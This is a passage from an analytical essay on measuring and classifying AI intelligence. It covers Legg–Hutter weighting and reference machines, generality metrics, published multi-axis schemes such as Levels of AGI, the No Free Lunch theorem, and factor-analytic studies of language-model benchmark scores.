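The Legg–Hutter weights look less arbitrary than those in the illustration because they depend only on each environment's complexity. But K measures complexity by program length, which depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A description that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to every K. However, K is an exponent in the score, so a translator only 20 bits long can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

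Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the ranking depends heavily on this choice. In one of their examples, the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none at all. A valid weighting can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever they do later.

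In general, for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI can score near the minimum if its builders and its scorers use different reference machines. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one fixed policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. If that environment has enough weight in the score, an agent that follows the policy scores near the maximum.

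The choice of machine does much less harm when a system only has to predict, because a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent may never recover from a bad choice, because it may avoid the actions that would show it was wrong. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike concludes that no theorem can show that the choice is harmless for AIXI.

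Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Requiring short translators also gives limited protection against bad machines, because in one version of the construction a bad machine can imitate a good one with at most ten extra bits.

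These theorems support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that for every Model X there is a Model Y with a very different ranking, but not their claim that Model Y is equally plausible. A weighting that rates doing nothing as almost perfectly intelligent is not a plausible alternative. Still, the theorems make it seem unlikely that mathematics alone will settle the weights. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training systems on as much data as possible from "interesting sources", which would leave part of the weighting to people's judgement about what is interesting.

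Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other if every computable environment counts, so even AIXI does not dominate a program that repeats the same action for ever. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which they choose different actions. An environment can lead to this situation and then give full reward for ever to an agent that acts like the first, and nothing to any other. The second agent gets less reward there, however good it is elsewhere.

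So dominance is useful only with a restricted list of abilities, which people have to draw up. Choosing the list is easier than choosing weights, because nobody has to say how much each ability is worth. Adding an ability can end one system's dominance over another but can't reverse it. Genewein and colleagues mention similarly restricting their own measure to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict restriction would sacrifice many of the guarantees that make AIXI the best possible agent.

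### Generality without intelligence

Separating savant systems from chess engines requires a measure of generality that is more than a high average. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how many an agent solves at each level. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. Its generality depends on whether it masters easier tasks before it succeeds at harder ones. An agent that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it is perfectly general, even if that level is low.

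Capability is Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh, where ψ(h) is the proportion of tasks an agent solves at difficulty *h*. A second quantity, M = ∫hψ(h)dh, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, so a simple average would not distinguish them. For the first agent, *M* is 12.5, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. For the second, *M* is 25, so the spread is 5 and generality is 0.2.

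Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use "savants" for specialists that are very capable at a particular set of tasks, a narrower meaning than Schneider's. They also describe the opposite case, an assistant that can do a wide range of things, but only simple ones, and so would be general without being very capable.

They found that capability and generality varied separately in real data. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Two programs designed around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones that followed other patterns. Among 496 people who solved visual mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. In an object-recognition task that compared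 humans, monkeys and neural networks, the correlation was 0.92, though the researchers warn that the design of the experiment may have caused it.

The measure avoids the need to choose weights but requires a definition of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for identifying species of iris, a neural network was the most capable under one definition, and a much simpler statistical method was the most capable under another. The choice of definition could matter even more when comparing people with AI. If difficulty is based on what people find hard, an AI for which different tasks are easy will seem less general than it would if difficulty were defined to suit that AI.

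A single scale works perfectly when two agents are both perfectly general on the same definition of difficulty. The more capable one then solves everything the other solves, so one number is enough to determine which tasks each can do. The less general the agents are, the less we can infer from their capability scores about whether either can do a given task.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend that evaluators measure generality rather than intelligence. They argue that developers can aim for breadth without assuming that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence or that a single inner capacity explains success. They also warn that two models with the same average may differ completely, since one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. However, their formula for spread differs from the original and oddly rates a system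 that solves everything up to difficulty 10 as less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 5. The original formula rates both as perfectly general.

### Realists and pluralists

The argument about weights reflects a deeper disagreement about whether intelligence is a single thing that a scale could measure. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists from pluralists. Realists believe that one universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that comparing intelligence across systems is impossible or meaningless.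 Oldenburg and colleagues classify the Legg–Hutter measure as realist, because adding up results from different environments assumes that the results are comparable.

Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a desert without landmarks but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit particular places. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "the same problem" exists only in the scientist's description. The ants are weak evidence against the Legg–Hutter measure, which already allows an agent to do well in one environment and badly in another. But they make it harder to decide how much weight deserts and forests should each get.

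Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if intelligence is whatever way of thinking suits a creature's surroundings, as pluralists hold, then every species that has survived is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, would then be more useful. Strict pluralism would also undermine the savant category, since calling a chatbot better than people at recall and worse at planning compares abilities across systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a more moderate position, comparing abilities one at a time but refusing to add them up.

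Realists can also be moderate. Oldenburg and colleagues note that one can believe in an ideal form of intelligence without thinking that all systems can be ranked in a single order, because different systems may be best under different limits on time, memory or energy. One can also believe that intelligence is a single process but test each domain separately, because nobody yet has a practical universal test.

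Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists see superintelligence as the main risk from AI, while pluralists worry more about particular harms such as biased software in criminal justice, though they acknowledge that many researchers take both seriously. The two views don't logically require different fears, since someone who thinks that mathematical and social skill have no common measure can still fear a machine that is far better than people at both.

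### When weights stop mattering

A quantity can be imprecise and still useful, as size is in the satire by Garfinkel and colleagues. People rarely have trouble saying which of two things is bigger, because height, weight and volume usually agree. When they disagree, people can compare each measurement separately. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a note by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who observes that some participants in the AI debate similarly prefer to discuss specific capabilities and avoid the term AGI. His examples are Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

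The word "intelligence" can be as useful as the word "size" if systems that are strong in one ability are usually strong in the others. Imagine a large population of systems with three abilities that vary equally widely. One evaluator gives 80% of the weight to the first ability, another gives 80% to the third, and both divide the rest equally. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the two sets of overall scores have a correlation of only 0.26, and the evaluators will often disagree about which system is better. If each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.9, the overall scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the two rankings are nearly the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the related point that success on different tasks must be strongly correlated for a more capable system to be likely to solve everything a less capable one solves.

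Correlations between abilities depend on which systems one includes. Suppose three AI models score (80, 30, 10), (95, 40, 20) and (99, 45, 25). Each dominates the one before, meaning it scores higher on every ability, so any set of weights ranks them in the same order. But none of them dominates a human who scores (50, 50, 50), and whether they rank above that person depends on the weights. Strong correlations among AI models would therefore justify a single scale for comparing models. On a scale that includes people, the weights matter little only if abilities are strongly correlated across people and AI systems together.

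## Published schemes that classify AI on several axes

Researchers can avoid the problem of weights by grading a system on several axes and never adding the grades together. Five published schemes do this or something close to it. They classify particular systems differently, partly because they serve different purposes, from tracking progress to deciding how closely people should supervise an agent.

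### Performance and generality

The best-known scheme comes from *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). The paper proposes a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, much as engineers have a standard scale for how much of the driving a car does itself. *Levels of AGI* reviews nine definitions of AGI and concludes that a good one should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. The definition should also leave out physical tasks and count abilities that a system has demonstrated, even if nobody has deployed it.

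"Levels of AGI" classifies systems in a table with a row for each level of performance and one column each for narrow and general systems. A system's performance level depends on how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
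|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
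| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The "Superhuman Narrow AI" cell includes the chess engine Stockfish. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level lower, perhaps because each lost a game in its match against a champion. A system's level also depends on whether Morris and colleagues count it as AI. They don't count a calculator, so it is at level 0 even though nobody can match it at arithmetic.

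A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging in most other areas, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they counted as Emerging AGI. The table also lists the best language models under Competent Narrow AI, for essays and coding only. The same chatbots therefore appear in two cells, neither of which describes them fully. The table has no separate cell for savant systems.

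Morris and colleagues recognize that abilities are uneven, and recommend that developers publish the mix of levels for each model. They add that the order in which AI acquires skills could affect safety. For example, a system that became strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

*Levels of AGI* leaves open which tasks a general system must be able to do and what proportion it must pass. It predicts that the proportion will be very high but below 100%, because people also fail at some tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the follow-up that lists ten cognitive faculties to test, says that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with people.

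*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "Broad" column between Narrow and General for "specialized generalists". These systems reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults in at least one speciality and do at least as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of other tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought that medical versions of language models came close in 2024. They treat specialized generalists as a stage on the way to AGI, with expert skill spreading from one domain to about 20% of typical tasks and then to about 90%.

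The new column covers an important group of systems, but it is an odd place for them. Columns stand for breadth, and a specialised generalist can be as broad as any other. It differs from other chatbots in how much its performance varies from task to task. A middle column would better suit a program that plays a dozen board games and does nothing else.

### Autonomy, efficacy and goals

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, on six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. More capable systems make higher levels possible, but designers and users decide which level to use. A company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

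In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives autonomy the same weight as generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous without being general or especially intelligent. A small language model is only general, and AlphaGo is only intelligent.

Some systems combine two of the three properties. A limited personal assistant that acts for its user is autonomous and general, while a brilliant system that only answers questions is general and intelligent. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system with all three properties, and thinks such systems pose the gravest dangers. In March 2025, he considered only humans to have all three.

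Aguirre's scheme is most useful if developers can raise one property without raising the others. In a footnote, he doubts that they can do this for long, because pushing hard on one property tends to increase the rest. He thinks it may be especially difficult to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He also names a series of types, from narrow AI, through general-purpose AI at the level of typical people and then of experts, to full AGI and superintelligence. Apart from narrow AI, these types again fall largely on a single scale. Aguirre admits that such labels are reductive, but keeps them because they mark thresholds in AI's effects on society.

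Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties, so that regulators and developers can match safeguards to the agent:

- Autonomy at level 1 means automating a single task while people directly supervise all the others. At level 4 the system handles everything itself in certain circumstances.
- Efficacy is the power to affect the world. It depends on how much an agent can change and on whether it works in a simulation, through people or directly on physical things.
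- Goal complexity runs from one simple aim, through breaking an aim into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit.
- Generality runs from a single task (1), through a family of related tasks such as board games (2) and several different domains (3), to most (4) or all (5) human cognitive domains.

They apply the grades to four real systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
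|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is much less general than Claude but has more power to cause immediate physical harm, which a single ranking by intelligence would hide. Profiles also change when people give a model new tools, memory or access to other software, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing an agent for each use.

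The efficacy scale has a gap for agents that act directly through software, such as by transferring money or editing a company's software. These agents aren't in a simulation, need no human go-between and touch no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude a 3, reasoning that it mostly works through people but can also operate software directly.

They criticise *Levels of AGI* for treating generality as yes-or-no, although it comes in degrees and forecasts of an agent's impact depend on the degree. This is a fair criticism of the table, which has only two columns, but less fair of the underlying definition, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower.

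Unlike the older table, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scheme does not include skill among its four properties, so its profiles can't distinguish a specialised superhuman system from an ordinary one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel speak of "mastery" without saying how much skill it requires, so a Go program that played like a decent club member could get the same profile as AlphaGo.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, assess agents on how they interact with their environment, learn, act autonomously, pursue goals and stay consistent over time, but not on breadth. They point out that people call a system an agent if it uses tools, pursues a goal over many steps or adapts with experience, though each needs a different test.

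### Services without a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, separates properties that people tend to bundle together when they imagine a superintelligence as one powerful agent. It does not assign grades.

One distinction is between competence, which is what a system can do now, and learning, which is how it becomes able to do more. People learn as they work, but a machine can be extremely competent without continuing to improve itself. For example, developers can train a translation program, freeze it and let millions of people use it without the program changing.

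Drexler also separates competence from unified agency. He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. If the services included developing new services, together they could do whatever a general intelligence can do, even if no program had lasting goals of its own. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of the world than any person has and still only translate. AI could speed up AI research with each tool helping people build better tools and none rewriting itself.

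Chatbots only partly fit this picture. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. But chatbots show that a system can be highly competent without constantly learning or having a standing goal. The same model can become an agent when someone gives it a goal and tools, a possibility Drexler allowed for. He warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could help people who want to do harm. His distinctions show that people can have superhuman services without a superhuman agent, but not that they will refrain from building one.

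### Learning and doing

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper whose four writers include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also separates learning from doing. It classifies definitions of AGI, rather than AI systems, on two axes. The first is whether an AI must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For instance, OpenAI's definition requires an AI that can do economically valuable human work, while Chollet's requires efficient learning.

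The paper then requires a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and finds that all the popular definitions fail. Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite machine could do well in every environment that a computer can simulate. Definitions based on a well-educated adult aren't consistent, because they count human abilities as general, while the paper considers them specialised. OpenAI's definition can't be assessed, because testers would have to keep adding new tasks forever.

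The paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need all these skills at once. Testers would measure how quickly it acquires new ones.

Speed of learning is worth measuring because new tasks keep appearing, but it raises the same weighting problem as skill. One system might learn a language in minutes and a board game in weeks, while another might do the reverse, so their ranking depends on how much each task counts. The result also depends on what each system knew beforehand and how much data and computing power it used. Chollet's definition adjusts for prior knowledge and experience, but the paper's measure, as stated, does not. The paper also doesn't specify what makes a task useful, so its scope is unclear.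 In any case, "any task humans can do" is as broad as the scope of several definitions the paper rejects, and its objection to calling this range general is largely about wording.

That dispute became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun made the remark on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis claimed only that a brain could learn anything computable given enough resources, a claim Elon Musk backed. The paper argues in response that real people can do neither and fail at most possible problems.

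Neither side's argument settles much. With unlimited memory and time, an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Failing at most possible problems may also not be a weakness. Suppose a problem consists of giving the right yes-or-no verdict for every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 combinations and therefore about 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of verdicts. Almost all of these sets have no pattern that would allow a description much shorter than a list of all 1,024 verdicts. A mind that could learn only the sets that do have a pattern would still be very general by any standard that matters to people.

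### No Free Lunch

The paper's main argument for specialisation relies on the No Free Lunch theorem: averaged equally over all possible problems, no method does better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for optimisation in 1997, and a related theorem covers learning.

For example, suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight possible strings, and so is one that always predicts the opposite of the second digit. Every other rule is also right for four, because each pair of opening digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another.

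The tie disappears once some strings are more common than others. Suppose half of all strings the programs are given are 000 or 111, and the other six strings split the remaining half equally. The repeating program is now right two-thirds of the time and its opposite only one-third. The real world has many such regularities, since objects persist, seasons return and most sentences follow grammar. A method that exploits them can beat its rivals across the whole range of problems people care about without contradicting the theorem.

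The theorem also gives specialists no advantage, since averaged over all possible problems, a specialist does no better than a generalist or a program that guesses at random. It does imply the paper's claim that a method succeeds by fitting the problems it faces. Whether a narrow fit works better than a broad one depends on what those problems have in common. The paper's preferred system would have to learn any human task, so it too must rely on regularities shared by a very wide range of problems.

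The paper also argues, without relying on the theorem, that a system with limited energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but shared knowledge can reduce the total training needed. For example, if each of a hundred tasks takes 10 units of training, and 9 of those cover the same background knowledge, a hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total and one generalist would need 109. Training on one task can also interfere with learning another, an effect called negative transfer, so the real saving might be smaller or might vanish. The paper acknowledges both shared knowledge and negative transfer.

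The practical evidence is mixed. AlphaFold is the paper's best example of specialisation, and Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. But he also notes that self-driving cars, though nominally narrow systems, need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. According to the paper, self-supervised learning, in which models learn from unlabelled data, gives the best results in most domains. Developers use the same method to give chatbots much of their breadth.

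The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. It makes an exception for general models that develop specialised parts internally or send each query to a suitable part. This exception weakens the conclusion considerably, because a single system of this kind could do both jobs well. The argument gives engineers a reason to expect specialised components, but little basis for predicting whether those components will belong to separate systems.

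### Four systems in five schemes

The schemes can be compared by how they classify four systems: Stockfish, AlphaFold, a leading chatbot of late 2026, and an agent that runs on the same model as the chatbot. Morris and colleagues classified Stockfish and AlphaFold in *Levels of AGI*. The other entries apply each scheme's definitions, using the published profiles of AlphaGo and earlier chatbots as a guide. The chatbot's level is a judgement because *Levels of AGI* requires a set of tasks that nobody has agreed on.

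| System | Levels of AGI | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Agent profile: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | AI services | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Superhuman Narrow AI | Intelligence only | 3, 1, 2, 1 | One service | No: it can't learn other tasks |
| AlphaFold | Superhuman Narrow AI | Intelligence only | 1, 2, 1, 1 | One service | No: it can't learn other tasks |
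| Chatbot | General AI, at least Competent | Generality and intelligence | 2, 2–3, 4, 4 | Many services from one model | Unclear: it adapts within a conversation |
| Same model as an agent | The same cell, at a higher autonomy level | All three | 4, 3–4, 4, 4 | An agent built on general services | Unclear: it can also practise and keep notes |

The schemes differ most on autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 because it chooses moves without supervision, as Stockfish also does. Aguirre doesn't count AlphaGo as autonomous, because he is interested in what a system does in the wider world. AlphaFold gets a 1 here because the whole prediction counts as one task, but it could get a 3 if each step counted separately. Morris and colleagues use scientific discovery, such as protein folding, to illustrate their second-highest level of autonomy, where the AI leads and people assist, but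 with AlphaFold the researchers lead.

The chatbot and the agent differ in some columns but not others because the schemes classify different things. Performance and generality in *Levels of AGI* describe what a model could do, so both uses of the model belong in the same cell. An agent profile describes a model along with its tools and setting. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a description of what it could do, since other people may later turn it into an agent. A company deciding what an agent may do with its bank account needs the agent profile.

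Skill matters a great deal in some columns and hardly at all in others. Stockfish is at the top level of performance in *Levels of AGI*, but its agent profile would be the same if it played at club level, and its playing strength does not count towards rating it as an adaptable intelligence. None of the schemes records how uneven the chatbot's abilities are, so its entries could all stay the same even if its worst few abilities became much worse.

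Such comparisons can test whether a scheme has a place for every system. *Levels of AGI* has no place for savant systems, and the efficacy scale has trouble with agents that act directly on software. Comparisons can also test whether people who apply the same rules reach the same grades, and AlphaFold's autonomy suggests that they may not.

A scheme's usefulness depends on what it is used for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates schemes on how well they could settle claims that AGI has arrived. It gives *Levels of AGI* high marks for making generality explicit and for stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It gives only partial marks for the percentile levels, which need more detail, and for revision, because *Levels of AGI* sets no fixed procedure for changing the levels or tests.

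Comparing schemes cannot show which kinds of AI exist, because anyone who grades three properties as high or low gets eight categories, whatever systems exist. The six levels of car automation are useful to regulators, though nobody supposes that cars fall naturally into six kinds. Evidence for real kinds would have to come from the systems themselves, for example if their abilities formed distinct clusters with few cases in between. Aguirre suspects that the three properties rise together, and Zhang and colleagues expect specialised generalists to gradually become experts at almost everything. Both are predictions about how abilities go together, and only measurements of many systems over time can test them.

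## Test scores, common factors and uneven profiles

Researchers use two kinds of study to measure how AI abilities go together. Factor studies compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the rest. Profile studies compare one model with people, ability by ability. Most factor studies have found that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between language models (the programs behind chatbots), which seems to support the linear model. Profile studies have found that the same models are very uneven by human standards, which seems to support the savant category, but the two findings are compatible.

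### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden variable, *g* or general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. Psychologists have since found the same pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

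Factor analysis uses the correlations between tests to look for such hidden variables. Suppose pupils' marks in algebra, geometry and physics rise and fall together, but are unrelated to their marks in singing. Two factors would then reproduce the correlations well, one for the first three subjects and one for singing. A factor that explains 80% of the variance accounts for 80% of the spread in scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that preserves as much of the spread as possible. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that factor analysis allows for errors peculiar to each test, such as those caused by confusing instructions, whereas principal component analysis treats all variation as shared.

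The percentages in different studies aren't directly comparable, because they also depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of *r*, the first component of *k* tests explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With *r* at 0.5, that is 75% for 2 tests, 60% for 5 and 51% for 39.

A factor also need not be a cause. Marks in different subjects might be correlated because some pupils are cleverer than others, or because some have parents who pay for tutoring in every subject. The correlations could look the same in both cases.

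### One dominant dimension

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first attempts to apply factor analysis to language models. It found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, and three factors: comprehension, predicting the next word, and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The study included barely more models than tasks, and its statistical model fitted the data poorly, though a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same factors.

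Later studies have usually found one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac used scores from a public leaderboard. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in its 2025 article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The index combines 39 benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into one score. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, then added newer models.

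| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half by one component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
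| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

Language models' test scores correlate even more closely than people's. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They suggest that this is partly because some of the tests contain thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. On the six shortest tests the average was 0.63, still well above the human figure. The tests also overlapped a good deal. Three composite tests of specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were almost the same test. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability.

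The common dimension is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using simple tests and models weaker than GPT-3.5. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests is 0.79 when both tests belong to the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they don't. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected only weak correlations, which was wrong for language models compared with one another on these tests.

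A single overall score still leaves out some differences in performance across benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six possible factor structures on more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. The best combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer from held-back data, it would rate the right answer as likelier 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a structure with only the general factor. They also found that an increase in model size can accompany better results on one benchmark and worse results on another.

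Epoch AI named its second dimension "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The dimension was borderline significant, but Epoch AI treats it as more than noise because it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

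These studies use "general" in an unusual sense. Ilić and Gignac describe a 2024 proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations rather than for a human level of ability, because general intelligence in people is also a pattern found at every level of ability. In this sense, only a population of models can show general intelligence, and every model in it could be weak. Ilić and Gignac call their own factor "artificial general ability" rather than claiming to have found artificial general intelligence, and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

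### Why models improve at everything together

Part of the correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that newer models outscore much older ones on almost any test, just as adults outscore toddlers. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. The first component then explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, so release dates account for some of the pattern but not most of it.

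Model size is another likely cause. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When he included the effect of size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method based on principal components. However, size can't be the only cause, because in Ilić and Gignac's data it correlated at 0.54 with general ability, which amounts to 29% of the variance. The general factor still has some use under this explanation, which suggests that abilities will rise together as long as developers improve models mainly by enlarging them, and may separate when developers turn to other methods.

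Krakauer argues that such a separation has begun. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the following six months, and 64% among later ones, many of which reason at length before answering. But the last group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

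His other evidence for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general component from five tests, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But when five tests have nearly equal weights, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and PhD-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and writing short programs (0.53).

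Even a strong and lasting general factor could have either of two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers who raise it improve everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Test scores would look nearly the same in both cases. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

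The distinction affects how long savant systems will last. Gaps would tend to close as models improve generally in a deep world, whereas in a contingent world a gap closes only if somebody finds it worth paying to close. A weakness that is unprofitable to fix could then persist for years alongside superhuman skill. Epoch AI suggests testing the two views with a benchmark of something unusual that models can't have practised. Such a benchmark is hard to design because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

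### Profiles against a human baseline

*A Definition of AGI*, whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, produced the best-known profiles. It divides intelligence into ten components, including reasoning, memory and perception, and gives each 10% of the total. A well-educated adult would score 100%. It puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and no later models have published scores. Because no component can contribute more than ten points, superhuman mathematics can't make up for a missing long-term memory. The total still reveals little about how uneven a system's abilities are. A system that reached 57% of the adult standard on every component would get the same total as a much more uneven one with full marks on five components and 14% on each of the other five.

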